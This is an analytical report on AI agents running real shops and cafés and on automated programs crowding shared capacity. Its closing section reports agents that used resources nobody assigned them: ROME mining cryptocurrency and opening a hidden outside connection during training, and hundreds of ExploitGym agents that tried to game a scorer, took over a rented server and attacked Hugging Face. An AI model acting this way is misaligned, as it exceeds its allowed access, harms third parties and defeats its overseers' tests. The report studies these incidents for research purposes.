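The Arena simulates both the vending machines and their customers, so no real money is lost when a machine goes bankrupt. Since 2025, several companies have also given AI agents real budgets and goods to sell to real customers. These trials test whether an agent can earn more than it costs to run. If it can't, self-supporting agents will stay rare, however easy they are to copy.

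### A fridge in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office that began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler and filled the shelves. Willison's post, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes Claudius's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

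The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Its worst loss came from a batch of metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same cola was free, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

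Discounts steadily hurt the shop's finances. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. The discount cuts the price to $2.25, so the shop loses 15 cents on nearly every sale. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed to end the discounts but brought them back within days.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also let Claudius see what each item had cost, research suppliers with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, a requirement Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Because the models, tools and instructions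 all changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Two copies of the same model are therefore probably a poor choice when one agent is meant to restrain the other.

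Some nights the two agents messaged each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic could treat this as a joke, but an agent that paid for its own model calls would have spent its earnings on those messages.

People still approved purchases, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick Claudius, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

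Andon Labs is more positive about the machine's later record. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that the machine was doing very well (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The French article *Andon Labs lance Pion* says that the best models could run the machine at a profit by late 2025. However, Anthropic's accounts cover margins on goods but not the cost of Claudius's model calls, so a profitable machine doesn't show that the agent could have paid for itself.

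### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses managed by AI agents. For a store in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude and started with two human employees. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café where people make the coffee.

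etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) gives the shop's figures after five months, and Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* gives the café's after a few weeks:

| | San Francisco shop | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | over $21,000 |
| Sales so far | about $20,000 | over $5,700 |
| Money left | just over $60,000 | under $5,000 |

Luna's model calls also cost about $20,000 over the five months. The shop's sales could have covered that bill only if the goods, rent and staff had been free. They may not have covered it even then, since a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, put revenue far below the computing bill.

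The true loss must be larger than the missing $40,000. The shop had $120,000 to spend, including its sales, and still held just over $60,000, so it had spent slightly less than $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the model calls to $20,000, which leaves under $2,500 for everything else. Yet Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Luna spent about $15,000 on stock in its first weeks, and the shop also had wages to pay. Unless the landlord waived some of the rent, Andon Labs must have paid part of these bills separately.

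Cheaper computing wouldn't save the shop, because its monthly sales of about $4,000 cover little more than half its rent. Some of Luna's decisions make this worse, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

The café's first month looks worse than a normal one because much of its early spending went on one-off costs. But in November, seven months after it opened, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's model calls cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. If nine customers spend $7 each, the café takes in $63, and the computing bill can use all of it, leaving nothing to pay for the coffee.

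Mona handled the paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and advertised for staff. It was worse at tracking supplies, and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Andon Labs attributes this to old orders dropping out of the limited text the model can consider at once (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). An agent with this problem would also have trouble tracking how much of a shared quota it had used.

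Both agents had a lot of help. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. One of its clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the store agent's voice 13 days after opening, describes which decisions it makes alone and which it takes to a human board.

The simulated vending machines raised the worry that agents told to make money would lie and fix prices, but the published accounts of the real shops mostly describe agents that are too soft. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, though it dismissed an employee in August for lateness and other offences. Petersson likes its friendliness but notes that more ruthless models earned more in tests. If agents had to fund themselves from their profits, the friendly ones might therefore be the first to go out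 of business, much as Hanson's colonists lose their place at the front if they spend resources on living well.

### Businesses without rent

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents compete to make the largest real profit by thinking up and starting software businesses, which avoid rent and most wages. Their ideas include a translation service, same-day funeral programmes and a business called Santa Picked Up. Eight of these businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The one with the smallest loss, $18, had made no sales.

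These agents needed customers more than computing power. Any of them could put up a website, but so could everybody else, and people don't come across a new website by chance. Running more copies of such an agent would add websites much faster than buyers.

Some agents raise money without selling anything useful. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which several language models work towards shared goals over the internet, agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, none of it meant to keep them running. In Spore.fun, another experiment, each agent issues its own crypto token and can use the proceeds to pay for servers and create offspring. People who buy the token often hope to resell it at a higher price. Their money can keep an agent running for a while, but it shows only that people will bet on the agent, not that its work is worth what it costs.

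Conway's Automaton, the template that stops when its wallet is empty, sets rules for spending but doesn't provide an income. OpenLife is still the clearest test of whether agents can cover their costs with what they earn, and its agents depended on an allowance.

### Bargaining for other people

Agents have done better when people supplied both the money and the demand. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 among 69 employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then bargained for each person in the office chat system. Nobody could step in until the deals were done. The agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

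Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from only one. In two of the others, each person had an equal chance of being represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. When Anthropic compared sales of the same items, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

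The users didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku, and rated deals by both models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference either.

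Paying for a stronger bargainer can turn into a race, like the ever faster negotiation that Tomašev and colleagues expect. If both sides use Opus, the seller's $2.68 gain and the buyer's $2.45 saving almost cancel, leaving the price 23 cents higher. The extra deals might be a benefit, since each presumably suits both sides. But every item could be sold only once, so Opus agents may have made some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

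One agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for $3 after its user told it that it could spend up to $5 on a gift. Anthropic keeps them in the office. The purchase is very different from an agent securing its own upkeep, because the user suggested it and the agent can't use the balls.

### Paying by the call

A person who uses a paid web service normally opens an account and enters a card number. Agents find both difficult, so several companies have developed ways for software to pay for each request. x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, takes its name from a code that web servers can send to mean "payment required". A purchase has four steps:

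1. The agent asks a service for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The service replies with the code, a price and the address of a wallet.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a crypto token whose value follows the dollar, and repeats its request with the payment attached.
4. The service, or a company that handles payments for it, checks the payment, collects the money and sends the forecast.

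Charging per call could turn some of the free services that agents crowd into private goods. At a tenth of a cent per call, an agent that sends 400 calls pays 40 cents, and one that sends a million pays $1,000. But a fixed price per call doesn't prevent crowding when demand suddenly rises.

The amounts are still small. One tracker recorded about $75,000 of sales by listed services in one month, valued at list price. That would cover ten months' rent on the San Francisco shop. One analyst reported that x402 payments fell steeply during 2026.

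Even these figures may overstate the trade, because anyone can open two wallets and pay one from the other. A seller that charges itself $1 a thousand times records $1,000 of sales and still has its money, minus the transaction fees. Sellers might do this to look popular or to collect a reward for high volume. The public ledger shows which wallet paid which, but not who owns them. A better count would group wallets that got their money from the same source and leave out payments that return to the payer. A steep fall in total payments could mean that real customers left or that sellers stopped paying themselves.

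A real payment may also come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. When an agent does pay, it usually spends its user's money, so even a growing total of payments wouldn't show that agents earn enough to cover their costs.

### What the agents competed for

The shop, the café and the online businesses competed mainly for customers. Luna's rivals include the other gift shops in the neighbourhood and Amazon, which also supplies many of Luna's products. When a customer buys a candle elsewhere, Luna loses income but can still get candles to sell. Luna paid Anthropic for its model calls, and none of the accounts describes one agent's use leaving too little for another.

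Project Deal came closer to competition over a shared resource, because there was only one of each item. Several agents wanted the same lab-grown ruby, and their bids raised its price from $60 to $65. But the ruby was a private good, and its price decided who got it. The program also called on agents in random order, so faster software gave them no advantage. The agents were bidding for people and didn't need the ruby to keep running.

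These trials therefore offer little evidence of how agents would treat a shared supply, and more of how many agents could afford to compete for it. So far, people have covered the agents' losses. The number of agents could grow before any can support itself, because a company may find it worth paying for an agent that loses money, as Andon Labs does for research. In September 2026 it opened its software, Pion, to other businesses through a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a web browser and access to a bank account. Unprofitable agents would put as much load on a model provider as the same number of profitable ones, for as long as their owners kept paying.

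## Automated programs that already compete for shared capacity

The shops and online businesses competed mainly for customers, but simpler programs have competed for scarce capacity for about two decades. Trading programs race to trade at out-of-date prices, bots fill public ledgers, and car chargers all switch on in the same hour, when electricity is cheap. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and work for owners who keep the proceeds, so they don't show whether agents built on language models would want resources for themselves. They are better evidence of how a crowd of programs responds to a price, a queue or a quota, because operators have changed those terms and recorded the results.

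### Races measured in microseconds

A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, should move in step with a fund that tracks the index, but over a single millisecond it often doesn't. When the futures price rises first, the fund is briefly too cheap, and a program can make a nearly safe profit by buying the fund and selling the contract. Economists call this latency arbitrage, because the profit goes to whoever reacts fastest to news that everyone can see.

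Cramton, Budish and Shim used timing data from exchanges to study these gaps in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). According to a Richmond Fed summary, the median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from exploiting the gaps stayed the same. Because faster programs closed the gaps sooner without reducing this profit, firms still had a reason to spend on speed, as in the contest model. They paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space beside the exchanges' computers.

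Other traders bear part of the cost. Suppose a firm offers a share for £10.00 and news makes it worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while ten rivals try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all eleven are equally fast, a rival's message arrives first ten times in eleven. The firm makes up for these losses by charging all its customers slightly more.

Ordinary exchange records leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order changes nothing on the exchange. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message, including failed orders, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser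 by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays inside its computers.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money, judging by the price one second later. But races made up about 22% of trading volume in the largest shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races. The exchange's messages don't record what firms spent on speed, so the $5 billion measures only the prize.

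Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at one price. Under present rules, a firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals wins every race in which nothing else differs. With batches a tenth of a second long, that lead matters only if news arrives in one particular 10-microsecond stretch before the deadline, about once in 10,000 times. If several firms want the same out-of-date offer, they have to outbid one another, so most of the profit goes to the firm that made the offer.

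Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Race profits came to 0.0053% of all trading outside races, and traders paid just over 0.03% to trade. The 17% is an estimate of what batching would save and was not measured on an exchange that tried it. Regulators have not agreed on whether to require batching or similar measures.

A language model takes far longer than a few microseconds to answer, so it would lose these races if it made each decision itself. But an agent could write or rent a fast program to race for it. Speed can also matter in slower races, since the shopping agents that usually took the first offer they received would reward a seller for replying a second sooner.

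### From bidding to spam on blockchains

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It records transactions in batches called blocks, and each block has room for a limited amount of computation. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, measures computation in units called gas, and the sender of each transaction offers a price per unit.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that profit from price differences on exchanges that run as programs on Ethereum. In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token at the normal price and sold it to that buyer in a single transaction. A transaction like this can cancel itself if either trade fails, so the first bot to get its transaction into a block takes the profit with almost no risk.

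The bots competed for first place by raising their offers for gas. In one contest that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot opened by offering 25.10 per unit. A second bot joined 1.6 seconds later at 25.00 and raised its offer to 28.75 after 31 milliseconds. The first bot raised its offer to 28.81 another 55 milliseconds later. Daian and colleagues found that the bots had taken in at least $6 million in total.

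The winning bot paid its fee to a miner, one of the operators whose computers assembled the blocks. Bidding therefore moved money from bots to miners and wasted less than building a faster network would have. However, Daian and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the bots' profits and fees were already large enough for miners to gain by rewriting past blocks and taking the money. A seller of priority also controls the order of transactions and may abuse that control.

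Newer networks made computation much cheaper, and many also hid pending transactions to protect users from bots that jumped ahead of them. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes how these changes replaced bidding with spam (MEV, or miner extractable value, is the profit available from controlling which transactions go into a block and in what order). A bot that can't see a trade coming can't bid for the place right behind it, so it keeps sending small programs that look up prices when they run and trade only if they find a gap between them.

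Flashbots examined one such bot on Base, a low-cost network that runs on top of Ethereum. One of its successful trades brought in 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees, but the bot failed about 350 times for each success. If that trade was typical, the bot could break even only if a failed attempt cost less than about three hundredths of a cent. At a cent per attempt, 12 cents would pay for at most twelve attempts. Potential revenue limits how much bots will spend, so when attempts become a hundred times cheaper, bots can make a hundred times as many and fill far more of the shared capacity.

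An agent would pay much more if it called a language model before each attempt. If each call cost a tenth of a cent, the calls for 350 attempts would cost 35 cents. But the agent could call the model once to write a bot, which would then send its attempts at the usual price.

On OP Mainnet, another low-cost network, spam bots used about 57% of the gas and paid about 9% of the fees. On Base, capacity grew from 15 million to 26 million units of gas a second between November 2024 and February 2025, while the amount left for everyone else stayed at roughly 12 million. The added capacity did not relieve congestion as it usually does, because the bots causing it were competing with each other and cheap capacity let them compete harder. Two operators sent more than 80% of the spam on Base.

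Flashbots is building the kind of auction it recommends as a remedy, so it has an interest in showing that spam is a serious problem. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reports similar figures for early 2025, when arbitrage bots used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, but about 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that spam used around a quarter of the gas on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. The three studies cover different periods and define spam differently. Flashbots, for instance, counts a transaction as spam if it checks prices at least four times and moves no tokens.

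They also disagree about what happens when capacity grows. Flashbots argues that bots take up most of any new capacity. Category Labs built a model in which spam bots keep entering until one more would earn nothing. In this model, if users' demand and capacity grow together, spam's share rises at first and then levels off. If only capacity grows, spam takes an increasing share of each addition until there is room for every user and every profitable bot.

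### Raising the price of an attempt

Base first tried limiting capacity. In June 2025 it cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam bots used 34% less gas, but everyone else used 24% less too.

In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised in several steps. Over the following months, spam's share of gas fell from around 26% to below 9%, while other use held steady or grew. A tiny fee matters much more to a bot that fails hundreds of times than to a person who makes one payment. Category Labs had no similar network without a minimum price for comparison, and the amount of spam also depends on how much people trade. Flashbots found that spam's share of Base's gas began to fall in early 2025, when trading in joke currencies declined, so the minimum price may not explain the whole drop.

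Monad, a newer network, charges for the gas a transaction reserves instead of the gas it uses. Failed attempts typically reserve a lot and use little, so this rule makes them more expensive.

Since April 2025, bidders on the Arbitrum network have competed in auctions for control of an express lane that gives transactions priority. The share of Arbitrum's transactions that failed fell from 13.83% before the auctions to 12.61% afterwards, according to *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025), but about 30% of transactions in the express lane failed. Kairos, the company that became the lane's main holder, resold access but apparently collected payment only when a transaction succeeded, which gives bots little reason to send fewer attempts. In one block, Kairos sent six transactions and received nothing for the four that failed.

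*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) is more favourable to the auctions. Using data from the two months before and after they began, it links them to fewer repeated submissions on Arbitrum, but also to more failures among transactions outside the express lane. The *Express Lane* study covers a longer period and finds that failures rose after Kairos, a reseller, became dominant in February 2026. The auctions may therefore have worked better before then.

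Bots also raise costs for services outside the network. Category Labs reports that companies that copy blockchain data and make it searchable stopped offering free access to Base's data because handling so many transactions had become too expensive. People who had used the free service without running bots lost it too.

### Car chargers and the cheap hour

Electricity suppliers often offer lower prices at night to move demand away from the early evening, and apps respond by charging electric cars when power is cheap. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, recorded this in 96 British homes, where software scheduled charging to fit each supplier's cheap period, typically 23:30 to 05:30. When they fed the records into simulated neighbourhood networks, a new peak formed at around 01:00. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, this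 peak exceeded the evening peak that engineers usually design networks for. With even more cars, it reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network.

Samende and colleagues propose giving each charging company a changing capacity band and paying it to spread out its customers' demand. They give no measurements of how well this works.

In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy on drivers in Alberta, Canada. They randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. Drivers in one group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in two off-peak periods, 10:00 to 14:00 and 22:00 to 06:00. Drivers in a second group earned the same rate for all home charging, but let an app choose the hours, as long as each car was ready when its owner needed it. A control group received neither offer.

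Few neighbours in Alberta own electric cars yet, so the researchers grouped cars into sets of ten and treated each set as if it shared one transformer, the device that supplies a handful of homes. They gave each imaginary transformer a capacity and measured how far demand exceeded it.

| | Cheap hours | App chose the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | down 70% | down 66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours | up 133% | down 20%, not statistically significant |
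| Average maximum demand, compared with control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |
| Cars that left the trial | 9 of 70 | 20 of 70 |

Lower prices did lead drivers to shift their charging, which rose by 54% in the cheap hours. But because they were all responding to the same price, they shifted at the same time, without any contact with one another. Similarly, a single traffic message led nearly every language model to choose the same road.

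Drivers overrode the app in only 44 of 5,743 cases. The 20 cars that dropped out are a bigger worry, but nine of them did so after password errors caused by the app's frequent connections to Tesla's system. The main results barely changed when the researchers assumed that every car that dropped out went back to charging like the control group. Neighbours who share a real transformer may also have similar routines, and the researchers found that groups of similar drivers overloaded their transformers more.

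A language model controlling a home battery might avoid charging at 22:00 because it predicts that neighbours' batteries will start then, but copies of the model in other homes could do the same and crowd a later hour.

### Coding agents on GitHub

Software built on language models has already strained GitHub, the website where many developers store and review code. In an April post by its chief technology officer, GitHub (2026) says that in October 2025 it began a plan to increase capacity tenfold, and that by February 2026 it knew it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. It attributes this mainly to developers' heavy use of coding agents.

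Merged pull requests, or code changes accepted into a project, peaked at 90 million in a month, compared with a 2025 monthly average of 43.2 million in GitHub's *Octoverse*. Users also created about 20 million new repositories, or project folders, in a month, compared with roughly 10 million at the 2025 rate of 230 a minute. Commits, or saved changes, seem to have grown much more, from nearly 100 million in August 2025 to a peak of 1.4 billion, but GitHub may have counted them differently in the two reports.

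One pull request can involve file storage, permission checks, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. If one of these slows down, programs waiting for it may resend their requests and slow it further. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and 1,100 new ones arrive each second. If programs resend every rejected request, the database receives 1,100 requests in the first second, 1,200 in the next and 2,000 in the tenth. Each coding agent may be doing what its user wants, even when it retries after an error.

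GitHub doesn't blame coding agents for the two April outages it describes. In one, a software defect undid changes that developers had already merged. In the other, a likely attack by a network of hijacked computers overloaded the search system. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that GitHub was already short of data-centre capacity and was moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The strain therefore came from both agents' demand and GitHub's limited spare capacity.

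In April GitHub's main responses were to add computing power, store copies of frequently requested data and separate its critical services so that a failure in one would be less likely to affect others. GitHub announced no new price or quota for agents in the post. By July it was also testing a form of rationing, according to its availability report for June (GitHub, 2026). The system dropped low-priority queries when databases came under stress, but only on 5% of real traffic. GitHub says this can prevent failures that users would notice. The system rations by the importance of the task, so a person and an agent making the same request should get the same treatment.

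### Which remedies worked

Charging for each attempt worked best where the waste came from huge numbers of nearly worthless attempts, as on Base. It might have less effect on traders in London, who compete for £2 at a time and could afford a much higher fee. The charge also has to apply to failed attempts, which apparently was not the case in the resold express lane on Arbitrum.

Alberta's cheap hours show that a price can change everyone's behaviour and still make an overload worse. Bailey and colleagues expect that hourly prices would probably add to the problem, because customers would crowd into even fewer cheap hours. They say the right price would vary by household as well as by hour, but doubt that customers or regulators would accept such a price. Central scheduling worked better for chargers, but it needs an operator that controls the charging of every car on a transformer and knows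 when each must be ready.

Quotas are simpler but can be indiscriminate. Base's smaller blocks cut ordinary use almost as much as spam. GitHub's method is more selective, but its operators have to judge correctly which queries matter least.

Batching reduces the reward for speed but makes everyone wait. Blockworks' *Solana Has a Spam Problem. Can It Be Fixed?* describes a version for Solana, a blockchain where 98% of arbitrage attempts failed and each cost about a hundredth of a cent. The system holds transactions for about 200 milliseconds while bots bid for priority. Flashbots, which supports such auctions, acknowledges that they limit how quickly a network can produce blocks.

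Neither charging study tested random delay, but a calculation gives an idea of its effect. Suppose ten cars each need three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If they all start at 22:00, they draw 70 kilowatts until 01:00. If each starts at a random time between 22:00 and 03:00, an average of six charge at once in the busiest hours, drawing 42 kilowatts. A perfect schedule that spread the charging evenly until 06:00 would draw about 26 kilowatts. Random delay therefore achieves more than half of the perfect schedule's reduction in peak demand, without the cars exchanging any information.

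Such a delay hardly affects drivers, because a car only has to be ready by morning. A trading bot that waited a random time would lose to faster bots, so the exchange or network would have to impose the delay on every bot.

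## Cases of AI agents taking resources nobody assigned them

In a few recorded cases, agents built on language models have used computers that nobody had given them, or that they had been given for another purpose. Trading bots and car chargers, by contrast, spend their owners' money on what an exchange or a power supplier offers. All of the language model agents were in training or taking tests at the time, and the evidence is much better for some cases than for others.

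### A training run and a cryptocurrency miner

The best-known case involves ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's long technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the case in a few paragraphs. While the team was training ROME with reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which processors solve puzzles to earn digital coins.

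The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept coming back at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The team concluded from the logs that the agent had acted on its own when it used graphics processors meant for training to do mining and, in one episode, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

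The team calls these events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". The phrase could mean that mining was a by-product of training an agent to run code freely, or that the agent sought money because money is useful. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence. A widely discussed forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, went further and claimed the agent had concluded that money would help it finish its task. A commenter pointed out that the team never wrote that.

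I think the mining was more likely a by-product of training. A coding task in a closed test environment offers little to buy, and the attempt ends before the agent could spend much. Mining also takes processors away from other work. Reinforcement learning can preserve a useless, unplanned habit because it scores whole attempts, so an irrelevant step in a successful attempt may be rewarded too.

The same discussion quotes a follow-up, attributed to Alibaba, that gives an even simpler explanation. A model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server reportedly decided to simulate a miner so that there would be something suspicious to find. According to the follow-up, this happened in a strictly isolated environment and affected nothing outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that the activity crossed the intended boundary, recurred over several runs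 and raised costs. I know of no other source for the follow-up.

It isn't certain that ROME did the mining. The team describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, some of which it produced with stronger models, so one reader suggested that one of those models was responsible. But the passage also mentions reinforcement learning records, which suggests it was ROME.

The team doesn't say how many coins were mined, how much processor time the mining used, or who controlled the wallet. The wallet would be the most useful clue. An address the agent made up would suggest imitation, and one belonging to a known criminal would suggest somebody had planted the mining program. If the agent had created a wallet and kept the key for later use, that would be real evidence of a plan.

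### Seven hundred agents with the same aim

The Hugging Face incident is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

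ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the expected answers, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so according to METR the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting those answers.

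METR used AI agents to sort the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
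| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This case is better evidence of instrumental resource seeking than ROME's mining, because the agents wrote down why they wanted access. They took over a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and used it to reach the internet and later to stage the attack. Trying hard to pass a test explains most of what they did more simply than a general appetite for resources does. None of the reasons in the table is to keep running longer or to earn money. But the agents still took servers, and Hugging Face was harmed.

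Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

### Why they pooled their work

These agents mostly helped one another, unlike the selfish users in the pool game. One reason is that a trick for fooling the scorer, unlike a commons, doesn't run out when many agents use it, so an agent loses nothing by sharing it. Producing the trick still took effort, which a selfish agent would have left to the others. METR looked for this kind of free-riding and didn't notice any.

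Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to run one, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise and argued that the result would "save hundreds". Explicit trades, in which one agent helped only if the other did too, were rare.

The agents that helped others often gave up little by doing so. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and many volunteers, including KAM1196A, believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, though the investigators did not examine this. An agent that gives away a result it can't use may behave differently when it is competing for the last free processor.

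The incident included small examples of crowding. On 4 July, before the main attack, heavy agent traffic caused an outage of the internal service that supplied software packages. Later, the message board's main list grew so long that it became a burden to read, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes to relieve the problem. The agents also adopted rules for shared files, such as naming one owner who could change them and letting others veto a change. These rules sometimes worked, but in other cases agents ignored a request to wait or overwrote each other's work. One agent asked for objections to a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. Agents with a common aim can still overload what they share, as the agents that all chose the same road did.

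### How far to trust the account

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. Some of the attackers ran on the same model. The agents reading the transcripts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied but couldn't rule it out. The table of reasons comes from this process, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

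OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. A reader quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum discussion of the report, objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms.

The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the agents' helpfulness towards one another came from specific training or would appear in other models.

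### Skills for self-replication

The agents in both cases ran on machines that their developers controlled. To keep running without its developer's support, an agent would need its own machine with a working copy of itself on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills to do this. These skills include obtaining computing power and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on some of these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

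The tests run in closed environments, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that a model that can do them all still might not manage the whole process. Suppose copying takes five separate skills and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. If its failures are independent, it completes all five in only 8% of attempts. If it can fail unnoticed and start again, it has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The risk therefore depends on whether someone is watching for failed attempts.

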